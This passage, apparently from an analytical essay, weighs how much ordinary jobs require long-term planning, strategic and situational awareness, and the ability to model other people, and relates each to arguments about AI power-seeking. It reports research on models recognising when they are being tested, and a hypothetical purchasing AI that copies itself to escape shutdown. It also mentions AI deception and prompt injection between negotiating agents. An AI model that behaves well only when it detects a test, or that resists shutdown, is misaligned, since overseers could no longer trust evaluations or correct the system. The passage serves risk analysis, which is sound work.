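|---|---|
| 1 day to 3 months | Machine operator or clerk |
| 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager |
| 1 to 2 years | Head of a department |
| 2 to 5 years | General manager |
| 5 to 10 years | Head of a business unit |
| 10 to 20 years | Executive in charge of several business units |
| 20 to 50 years | Chief executive of a very large corporation |

Organisations have far more clerks and operators than executives, so most workers would fall into the lowest levels on this scale, with time spans of less than a year. Jaques thought time span measured how much responsibility a job carries. He reported that people whose jobs had the same time span tended to name similar pay as fair, even if they did very different work.

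Critics doubted that a single number could capture the difficulty of a job. A surgeon may finish an operation in three hours, but that doesn't make surgery simpler than running a small warehouse for a year. The measure also depends on what managers say about deadlines, which they may never have set explicitly. And a chief executive with a 20-year project may spend most days on things that are due by Friday. The scale is probably more useful as a rough ranking than as a measure of how far ahead people think.

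The time spans are also measured in calendar time. An AI that took over the five-month casting order would need to remember the order, check on it and react if it ran late, but it might do all this in a few minutes of computing. A job with a long time span therefore requires some planning ability, but not necessarily the ability to work for months at a stretch.

In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021), the economist David Deming used job advertisements to estimate that the share of jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018. In his economic model, workers predict what different actions would produce and choose between them, much like planning as Carlsmith describes it. Their predictions become more accurate with experience, which Deming uses to help explain why American workers' peak earning age rose from the late 30s to the mid-50s.

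These numbers suggest that choosing actions by their expected results is common at work and becoming more so. But a decision may look only minutes ahead, as when a nurse decides which patient to see first. Job advertisements also show what employers ask for, which can change with fashion and may include decision-making where it is useful but not necessary. Deming's work is therefore better evidence that jobs need people to choose between actions than that they need long plans.

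### What AI systems can carry through

The best-known measurements of how AI handles long tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. The tasks came from two collections called HCAST and RE-Bench, plus 66 new shorter ones, and took people anywhere from a second to 16 hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. One can write the curve as

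p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a task takes a human expert, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of two hours.

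The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considered its tasks too few or too easy to measure longer horizons reliably. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth partly to better reasoning and tool use, but mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, an ability that planning involves and a thermostat or a two-page plan lacks.

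The exact values are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long those would take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such problems matter in a forum analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had timed people who were consistently faster or slower than average, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 12 hours into about 5 or about 28.

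It is also unclear how much harder longer tasks are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

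A larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original ones all involved software engineering or research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of further differences: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require the system to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark says almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, because a model that used to lose track after four minutes and now manages several hours has gained something that any long job needs. But the tasks leave out much of what makes a purchasing director's long plans go wrong, such as a supplier who changes his mind.

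In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

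OpenAI's internal figures also suggest shorter horizons in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. They still struggled to plan experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

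The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures and data from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks AI can do. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to score them. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI and METR tested different models on different work, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, eight months after METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks. Differences between the models probably don't explain the whole gap.

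Two other benchmarks cover a wider range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and purchasing agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

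AI agents did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, than on GDPval a month earlier. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, which took them an average of about 29 hours. Evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. That agent is a year older than the ones in OpenAI's October figures, so its score is weak evidence of what the newest systems can do. Poor planning explains only part of the difference from GDPval, because many of the freelance projects also required video, sound or three-dimensional design, which AI handled badly.

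In both benchmarks, the AI gets quite precise instructions about what to produce. A GDPval task comes with instructions and often with reference files, and the AI submits its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback from a client. When OpenAI's researchers removed some context from the instructions, GPT-5 did worse. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index also starts with a written brief and the files the freelancer received. At the pump maker, by contrast, somebody has to notice in April, without a brief, that September's castings need ordering.

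## Understanding how power works and one's own place in it

A factory buyer who notices in April that September's castings need ordering has to know how long the foundry takes and what the factory plans to build. She doesn't need to know who controls the company's bank account, or who would take over if that person fell ill. An AI system seeking power would need to know such things about the company, and similar things about itself.

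Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness draw on both. One of them is "what would happen if I had access to more computing power". To answer it, a system has to know what computing power costs, who sells it and what people can do with it. It also has to know that it is a program running on computers, so that extra ones would let it work faster or run more copies. And to count as strategically aware, it has to use the answer when making plans. We can therefore divide strategic awareness into three layers:

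- general knowledge of how money, law, institutions and technology give people power, for instance that whoever holds the only administrator password can lock everyone else out;
- situational awareness, such as knowing that one is an AI model, which company runs it and what it has permission to do;
- use of this knowledge in choosing actions.

A system can understand its own situation without understanding how power works, or the reverse. A program that monitors a server may keep exact track of its own memory use and next restart but contain no information about money or law. A language model may explain bankruptcy law well but be wrong about which company made the model. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on how AI systems mislead people, similarly divides the abilities needed for deception into perceiving the world and oneself, planning, and carrying out the deception.

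Laine and colleagues (2024), who built a well-known test of situational awareness, define it more broadly to include acting on the knowledge. Keeping the two apart is useful because a system may know where it runs and never use that information.

### Seven kinds of work

| Work | General knowledge of power | Situational awareness | Use in choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go (AlphaGo) | None | None | None |
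| Driving a car | None beyond traffic rules | Own position, speed and faults | Only to drive safely |
| Translating | Some, for legal and business texts | Almost none | Only to choose words |
| Predicting protein structures | None | None | None |
| Planning data-centre capacity | Money, contracts and computing | Almost none | To expand the employer's capacity |
| Corporate strategy | Nearly all of it | The firm's position and the limits of one's own authority | To strengthen the firm |
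| Lobbying | Mostly law and institutions | One's own standing with officials | To give the client influence |

AlphaGo would win more often if it had more computers, because extra computing time improves its moves. But it models only the board, so it can't plan to get more computers. Similarly, a protein-structure model only takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and predicts the shape they fold into. Drug companies may earn billions from such predictions, but information about those earnings doesn't help the model predict the shape.

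A self-driving car needs only a little situational awareness. It has to track its location and speed and detect when a camera has failed. It can drive well without information about the company that trained it or the people who could take it off the road.

Translation is harder to classify. In 2021, machines seemed to translate without strategic awareness, but a careless translator of a shareholder agreement could turn a right to block a sale into a right to be told about it. Avoiding this mistake takes some understanding of how contracts give people power. The translator uses that understanding only to choose words, and the right words would be the same whether a person or a machine chose them.

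A data-centre capacity planner's job is to answer Carlsmith's question about computing power, with "the company" in place of "I". For example, the planner might work out what would happen if the company had another 5,000 chips next year. A good answer covers electricity contracts, delivery times and which customers would pay. An AI system that did this job might run in the same data centre it was planning for, as one of the listed programs that need computing time. It could do the job without knowing which program it was, but that is the only extra fact it would need to ask the same question about itself.

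A corporate strategist has to understand power and act on it. Firms pay strategists to find ways to gain power, such as buying the only supplier of an important part or tying a rival's customers into five-year contracts. Carlsmith therefore expects organisations with business, military or political aims to want AI systems capable of "recognizing and using available levers of real-world power". Strategists need to know little about their own position to do this work, apart from details such as which decisions belong to the board.

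Lobbyists also use their knowledge of how power works, such as which committee can stop a bill. But they have to think about their own position more than strategists do, because their influence depends on who officials think they are. An AI lobbyist that forgot it was an AI might promise to attend a dinner, and the official would trust it less when it didn't come.

None of these seven jobs requires the worker to seek power for itself. But Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness doesn't specify whose power a system has to understand, so a good AI strategist would meet most of the definition while working faithfully for the firm. It would mainly lack a reason to apply the same reasoning to its own situation.

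### How much of this ordinary work needs

The main argument that many jobs need strategic awareness is based on Carlsmith's link between it and a basic capacity to understand what is going on. Suppose an invoice clerk at the pump maker gets an email from someone who claims to be the managing director and wants €40,000 transferred within the hour. To recognise the fraud, the clerk has to know who can authorise payments and why a stranger would impersonate one of them. A clerk with no understanding of power could lose the company a lot of money, though few people would say that processing invoices requires such an understanding.

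A similar argument applies to situational awareness. An AI system that handles purchasing for weeks has to know its spending limit and which databases it can open. If the IT department plans to restart it on Sunday, it should save its work and hand over urgent orders on Saturday. A system that does this already represents being turned off and some of the consequences. Carlsmith's other test question, about stopping humans from turning it off, requires this among other things.

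But most of what workers need to know is specific to their own workplace. The clerk can follow a one-page list of who may approve which payments without knowing why companies have such lists. The purchasing system can plan around Sunday's restart without predicting what would happen if it resisted. Jobs that require reasoning about one's own training are rarer still. A human equivalent would be a nursing job that required the nurse to consider how her teachers had shaped her motives.

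The local-knowledge argument seems right about what most jobs require. But Carlsmith requires only a low level of understanding, since a system only has to answer his questions about as well as humans can. The invoice clerk could probably explain in a few sentences what would happen if she had the password to the company's bank account. Her job doesn't use this understanding, but her employer couldn't find a human clerk without it. The employer might be able to choose an AI without it, if somebody could build a system that knew the payment rules and little else.

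### Knowledge that comes with the training text

Training a model on internet text mostly rules out that choice, as Carlsmith pointed out. As the model learns language, it also learns about power from court judgments, price lists for rented servers, histories of coups and stories about computers that refuse to shut down.

This argument is strongest for general knowledge of power. It is weaker for situational awareness, because people wrote most of the training text before the model existed, so that text doesn't include the model's name or where it runs. It does include a lot about language models in general and how companies test them. Developers supply more specific facts by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples) to describe itself as an AI assistant. They may also add the date and a list of its tools to its instructions.

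Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could study these stages separately because the developers of the Olmo models publish versions from several points in training. They looked for patterns of internal activity that differ between test questions and ordinary user requests. The version that had learned only to predict text already had a usable pattern, which became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning and changed little after that.

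Fine-tuning appears to contribute a lot to a model's ability to recognise tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 models whether conversations came from tests or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions scored between 0.05 and 0.17 higher than the same models without that training, whereas making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07. A developer who makes a model more useful as an assistant may therefore make it better at recognising tests.

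*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a description of a test, without any examples of how to pass it. The models could then pass it, which suggests that knowledge from training text can affect what a model does, at least in a simple test.

A developer could try to avoid all this by training on narrower data. This can work very well, as it has for predicting protein structures, but biologists had already collected a large set of known structures to train on. Carlsmith points out that comparable data would be hard to find for designing a good railway system or being an effective chief executive. A purchasing system trained only on the pump maker's old orders might be able to buy gaskets, but it would handle a port strike badly if the company's files contained only two emails about the last one.

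A less drastic option is to remove discussion of AI systems, tests and shutdown from internet text before training on it. This might have little effect on a purchasing system's performance and a larger effect on a data-centre planner's. However, Carlsmith warns that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking information. A model that has read thousands of software manuals could probably work out that programs run on servers and that administrators can stop them. Removing general knowledge of power would be harder still, because a model learns about power from the same contracts, business news and history that make it useful to a business.

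Companies can also use a general model narrowly. The pump maker could have it translate contracts without letting it send emails or remember earlier jobs. The model would still have the knowledge but few occasions to act on it. Carlsmith considers a similar arrangement, in which a system has broad abilities but plans with strategic awareness only on a narrow set of inputs.

Narrow use also has drawbacks. Carlsmith notes that specialised systems may adapt badly when tasks change, and that it is easier to have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. He borrows Ben Garfinkel's comparison to the iPhone, which people carry even though its camera and torch are worse than the best separate ones. A company might start with a translation tool and later let it email suppliers about unclear clauses, because this saves someone an hour a day.

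Restricting a model to narrow use seems worthwhile for translation, because the work gives the model no reason to act on its knowledge of power. The restriction offers little protection in corporate strategy, where the job requires acting on that knowledge.

### Measuring situational awareness

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model to recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, or work out whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Others give instructions that the model can follow only if it knows what it is. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that models such as Claude 3 Opus scored far above chance on this and similar benchmarks and were getting closer to human experts, but Laine and colleagues found Claude 3 Opus far from the human baseline on some tasks.

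Much of the later research examines whether models recognise tests. This matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass an evaluation and then misbehave in deployment. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, and the evidence for each is quite different.

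The best-known result on whether models can tell tests from real use comes from Needham and colleagues (2025). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the leading models in that study scored about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 smaller models that anyone can download. On 500 chat conversations, the best of these scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The smallest models were close to guessing.

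Models mention the possibility of a test much less often than these scores might suggest. Heidari and colleagues gave six downloadable models 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, collected three answers to each, and had GPT-5.4 check the answers for signs that the model suspected a test. It found at least a weak sign in 0.17% to 6.1% of answers, depending on the model. These figures may be too low because the researchers had told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower rating when in doubt. The internal patterns barely helped predict which answers would contain such a sign. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the test-like side of the pattern, it mentioned tests more often.

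The leading AI companies report more of this awareness of being tested. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model recognises tests at significant rates and doesn't always show this in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of test conversations the model's internal activity suggested it was considering whether it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests better and mention them less, partly because recognition would become automatic. By contrast, Anthropic found that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

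Bengio and colleagues list models' growing ability to tell tests from real use among the reasons safety testing before release has become harder. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. OpenAI also acknowledges that test recognition limits what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra show.

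There is less evidence that models act on this recognition. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and varied what they told the models about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to about 13% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to about 12% when it described the situation as real. Because the two drops were similar, the models may have become more careful whenever a prompt drew attention to the stakes, rather than behaving well for a grader.

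### Self-knowledge or memorised text

A model that identifies a test question may have worked out its situation, or the question may have been in its training data, since many tests are public and end up there. Uuk and colleagues, who rate the evidence for situational awareness as leaning slightly negative, consider this the main weakness of the positive studies. They raise a similar doubt about models that describe themselves correctly, because a model can learn the right phrases from examples. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset also correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the dataset may partly measure general knowledge.

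Devbunova tested a related possibility, that models that appear to recognise tests are really recognising a format. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, while real users write however they like. She trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as real use. When she rewrote chat messages in benchmark format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. After she retrained it on data that mixed the formats, this error fell to 7.2%. The model's activity therefore seems to contain some information about tests beyond their format. However, all her real-use examples came from one collection of chats, so the retrained classifier might have learned to recognise that collection.

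When Nayan and colleagues questioned models directly using the same mixed data, the best score fell to 0.622. Some models that had seemed fairly good at spotting tests dropped to chance. Even neutral rewording of questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. A model with a firm grasp of its situation shouldn't be so sensitive to wording. Heidari and colleagues partly avoided the format problem by finding their pattern with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an AI evaluator. But they then checked the pattern on chat messages and honesty questions, which differ in many other ways.

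Other experiments test for self-knowledge that a model couldn't have copied from text. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It could on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks in a restricted environment that required reasoning about their own situation. The models failed, though newer ones might do better. Uuk and colleagues consider this the most carefully designed of the six studies they reviewed.

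For power-seeking, it may not matter much whether a model learned a fact about itself from text. People learn from books that they have a liver, and can still consider this when deciding how much to drink. A purchasing system that has only read that administrators can shut down software could use that fact in a plan to copy itself to another server. Memorised text would help it less in recognising a test. If the pump maker's auditor invented a supplier to see whether the system would pay a suspicious invoice, no public benchmark would contain that supplier, so the system would have to work out from the invoice and the company's records that it was being tested.

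## Modelling other people and AI systems

Modelling another agent means working out its beliefs, wants and likely responses. An auditor who invents a supplier to test a purchasing system does this when guessing which details would make the invoice convincing. The system would need to do the same to recognise the test, by working out why somebody might send such an invoice. A system that sought power would need this ability to deal with anyone who could help or stop it. Nurses, teachers and salespeople also need it, to varying degrees.

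### Four degrees in one negotiation

Suppose the pump maker needs 400 castings. Its buyer can get them from a distant foundry for €95 each, so that is her reservation price, the most she would pay a nearer foundry. The nearer foundry's sales manager won't sell below €80, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price between €80 and €95 leaves both sides better off, so they are bargaining over €15 a casting, or €6,000 in all.

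The simplest form of modelling is working out what someone wants. The sales manager asks for €100, but he also asks three times when the buyer could confirm the order. She infers that he is short of work for next month and might accept a lower price if she decides quickly.

Tracking someone's false beliefs is harder. The sales manager mentions that a third foundry has been quoting €84, but the buyer knows it closed last week. He thinks she can buy elsewhere for €84, when her real alternative costs €95. To use his mistake, she has to keep track of what he believes about the market as well as what she knows.

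She also has to predict how he will respond to her own moves. She is sure he would accept €83 as a final price, because he thinks she could otherwise pay €84 elsewhere. She gives €81 only a 60% chance, since he might prefer to wait for another customer. If he refuses, she pays €95. Her expected savings are:

Final offer of €83: 1 × 400 × (95 − 83) = €4,800

Final offer of €81: 0.6 × 400 × (95 − 81) = €3,360

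So she aims for €83. To get there, she has to reason about what he expects of her. He expects buyers to start low, so if she opened at €83, he would treat it as a first bid and hold out for more. She therefore opens at €78 and lets him talk her up. She also avoids jumping to €90, because no buyer with an €84 alternative would offer that, and he would realise that the alternative had gone.

### Modelling people without influencing them

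Influencing people often draws on a model of them, but it is different from modelling them. The buyer doesn't change what the sales manager believes by noticing that he is mistaken, but when she opens at €78, she is trying to change what he believes about her limit.

An agent can also influence people without modelling them. A supermarket can put sweets beside the till because sales go up, without any theory of what shoppers are thinking. Deception can work this way too. *AI Deception* notes that cognitive scientists connect deception with theory of mind, but defines AI deception by its effects. A system deceives someone if its output gives them a belief at odds with the system's own, they act reasonably on that belief, and their action benefits or could benefit the system. The definition comes from research on animal signals, where a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes can fool a bird without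 any idea of what birds believe. An AI that persuades or deceives people may therefore have modelled them in detail or hardly at all.

### Which work needs which degree

The table gives the most demanding degree that each kind of work regularly calls for.

| Work | Degree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry, laboratory analysis | Little or none | A technician measures the lead in a water sample |
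| Care | Reading wants | A patient with dementia refuses lunch because her tooth hurts |
| Teaching | Tracking false beliefs | A pupil thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.5 because 35 is larger than 5 |
| Sales | Predicting responses | A salesperson wonders whether mentioning the cheaper model will win trust or lose the sale |
| Management | Predicting responses, sometimes reasoning about expectations | A hiring freeze may start rumours of redundancies |
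| Negotiation | Reasoning about expectations | A quick concession suggests that more will follow |
| Litigation | Reasoning about expectations | A lawyer delays a settlement offer so that the other side won't take it as a sign of doubt |

The academic degree a job requires doesn't determine how much skill at modelling people it takes. A carer whose patient can't speak may need to be far better at working out what someone wants than a lawyer who can ask her client.

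Modelling others helps with some of this work but isn't required. A recorded lesson can teach decimals to many pupils without anyone knowing what those pupils believe, although it won't help a pupil who misunderstands decimals in an unusual way. A salesperson can follow a script. Litigation comes closer to requiring the ability to model others, because a lawyer who can't anticipate her opponent will keep losing to lawyers who can.

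### Social skills in the US labour market

The best-known evidence on how much American work involves other people comes from *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), in which the economist David Deming ranked occupations by their 1998 O*NET ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. He combined the ranking with census and survey data on employment, and divided occupations into four groups by whether they ranked in the upper or lower half for social skills and for mathematics.

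| Social skills | Mathematics | Change in share of US employment, 1980 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | +7.2 percentage points |
| High | Low | +4.6 |
| Low | High | −3.3 |
| Low | Low | About −8.5 |

The last figure follows from the other three, because the changes must add up to zero. Jobs high in social skills therefore gained 11.8 percentage points in all. Wages also rose more in jobs that ranked high on both skills (about 26%) than in jobs that combined a lot of mathematics with little social interaction (5.9%).

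Deming explains this with a model in which workers trade tasks, much as countries trade goods. Colleagues produce more when each does what they are relatively good at, but dividing up the work takes coordination, which social skills make easier. He also argued that computers were poor substitutes for people in social tasks because programmers couldn't write down the rules for reading others. That argument was reasonable in 2017 but is weaker now, because language models learn from examples and don't need anyone to write the rules.

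Deming also compared Americans aged 25 to 33 in the late 1980s and early 1990s with people of the same age between 2004 and 2012. A one-standard-deviation increase in social skills was associated with a chance of full-time work that was 0.7 percentage points higher in the earlier group and 3 percentage points higher in the later one. Kim and Kwon (2024) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* that the growing return to social skills went mostly to workers with a college education.

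These studies are only loosely about modelling other agents. Deming says that human interaction requires theory of mind, but when he compared generations, he measured social skills by how sociable people said they were. A shy accountant may still be good at noticing that a client is hiding something. O*NET defines coordination as adjusting one's actions to those of others, which two people carrying a piano downstairs can do without thinking much about each other's beliefs. The employment figures are better evidence for the growth of work with other people than for how much modelling that work requires.

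In a later update, *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and Summers found that management, business, education and healthcare jobs kept growing. But jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which had shrunk slightly as a share of employment between 2000 and 2012, grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Retail sales, which involves constant human contact, lost 850,000 workers between 2013 and 2023, and its share of employment fell from 7.5% to 5.7%.

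Deming and colleagues attribute much of the retail decline to online shops, which use AI to recommend products based on what customers have looked at and bought. Such a program predicts what a customer wants without needing to represent what she believes or expects. Good shop assistants use a richer understanding of their customers, but a lot of everyday selling apparently doesn't require it.

### Cooperation and opposition

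Teachers and litigators both model other people, whether to help a pupil or to beat an opponent. If the two purposes required different skills, a developer could perhaps build an AI that was good at teaching but bad at outwitting its overseers.

There is a good case that modelling an opponent is a different ability from modelling a cooperative partner. A partner tells you what he wants and corrects your mistakes, while an opponent conceals what he wants, plants false clues, and changes his plan once he guesses you have predicted it. Someone could be an excellent teacher for 30 years without practising against that kind of resistance. People who cooperate well also seem to be bad at detecting concealment. When the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of about 200 studies of lie detection, they found that people told lies from truths only 54% of the time,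 compared with 50% for guessing.

One reply is that people may detect lies badly because liars give few clues, in which case even a perfect model of human psychology would not help much. Cooperative work also involves plenty of concealment. Patients understate how much they drink, and pupils nod when they haven't understood. Doctors and teachers who notice this are doing what a fraud investigator does, though usually to help the person concealing something.

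An experiment with children provides more direct evidence that the two uses share an ability. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) worked with three-year-olds who did not lie in a hiding game, even though lying would have won them a treat. They taught some of the children that people can hold false beliefs, and those children became more likely to deceive their opponent than children who had received other training.

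The reply seems mostly right. Working out what people want and keeping track of their false beliefs seem to take the same skill whether a system is helping them or competing with them. Opposition demands the most extra skill at the more demanding degrees, where each side adapts to the other's predictions, and a system trained only to help might be weak there at first. But companies also want AI for negotiation, litigation and fraud detection, so many developers will have a reason to train for opposition. A system that can predict how a supplier will react also has most of what it needs to predict how its own director will react.

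### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists usually test children's theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Children under about four tend to say that Anna will look on the shelf.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested language models on 40 tasks. To solve a task, a model had to answer all eight versions of a story correctly, including versions in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

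As with situational awareness, memorised text could explain such scores, since psychology textbooks contain many of these stories. Tomer Ullman tested altered versions of them in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would expect chocolate.

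Later tests used new material and more varied questions. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of hints, false beliefs and misdirection, but did worse at recognising faux pas, in which someone accidentally says something hurtful. Further questions suggested that it often interpreted the situation correctly but avoided committing to an answer.

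Gu and colleagues (2024) used a test called *SimpleToM* to check whether models can tell what a person believes and, separately, whether they can predict what she will do. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o was nearly always right on questions such as whether she knows about the mould, but only about half the time on questions such as whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. The reasoning model o1-preview did considerably better.

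These models are at least two years old, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. Success on the tests is also limited evidence, even for newer models, because each test story contains only a few relevant facts and ends with a question about somebody's beliefs. The buyer at the pump maker had to notice, unprompted, that one remark about a rival foundry revealed a false belief worth €11 a casting.

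### Cicero and negotiating agents

Games and negotiations test whether a system can act on its predictions of what others will do. In 2022, Meta published Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power. Players make private agreements and then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves in response, and used a language model to write messages that fitted its plan. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

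Cicero predicted the moves of allies and enemies by the same method, which fits the view that cooperating with others and opposing them use the same ability. However, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through strategy and was still poor at persuasion and deception. Its models of other players were also limited to Diplomacy, so it could predict that Austria would attack Italy but could not use the fact that Austria's player was a tired student.

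Current language models can negotiate over a wide range of things. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Some agents tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to get the other agent to obey them. This wouldn't work on a human sales manager, so a negotiator modelling an AI opponent has to account for weaknesses that people don't have.

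An AI opponent may also be easier to predict than a person. If the foundry's negotiator runs on a model that anyone can use, the pump maker can test 100 opening offers on its own copy of that model before sending one.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of model affects the price. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents buy and sell consumer goods for imaginary clients. Stronger models got better deals, and some agents exceeded their budgets or agreed to unreasonable terms. In Anthropic's Project Deal, published in 2026, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals. Employees with a stronger model generally got better prices, and those with a weaker one mostly didn't notice that they had done worse.

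A good price is only indirect evidence that an agent has modelled the other side. An agent that refused to pay more than €84 for any casting would do well against the pump maker's supplier without knowing anything about him. Evaluators would learn more by asking each agent to estimate the other's reservation price during the negotiation and comparing the estimate with the real figure.

### Persuasion against experts

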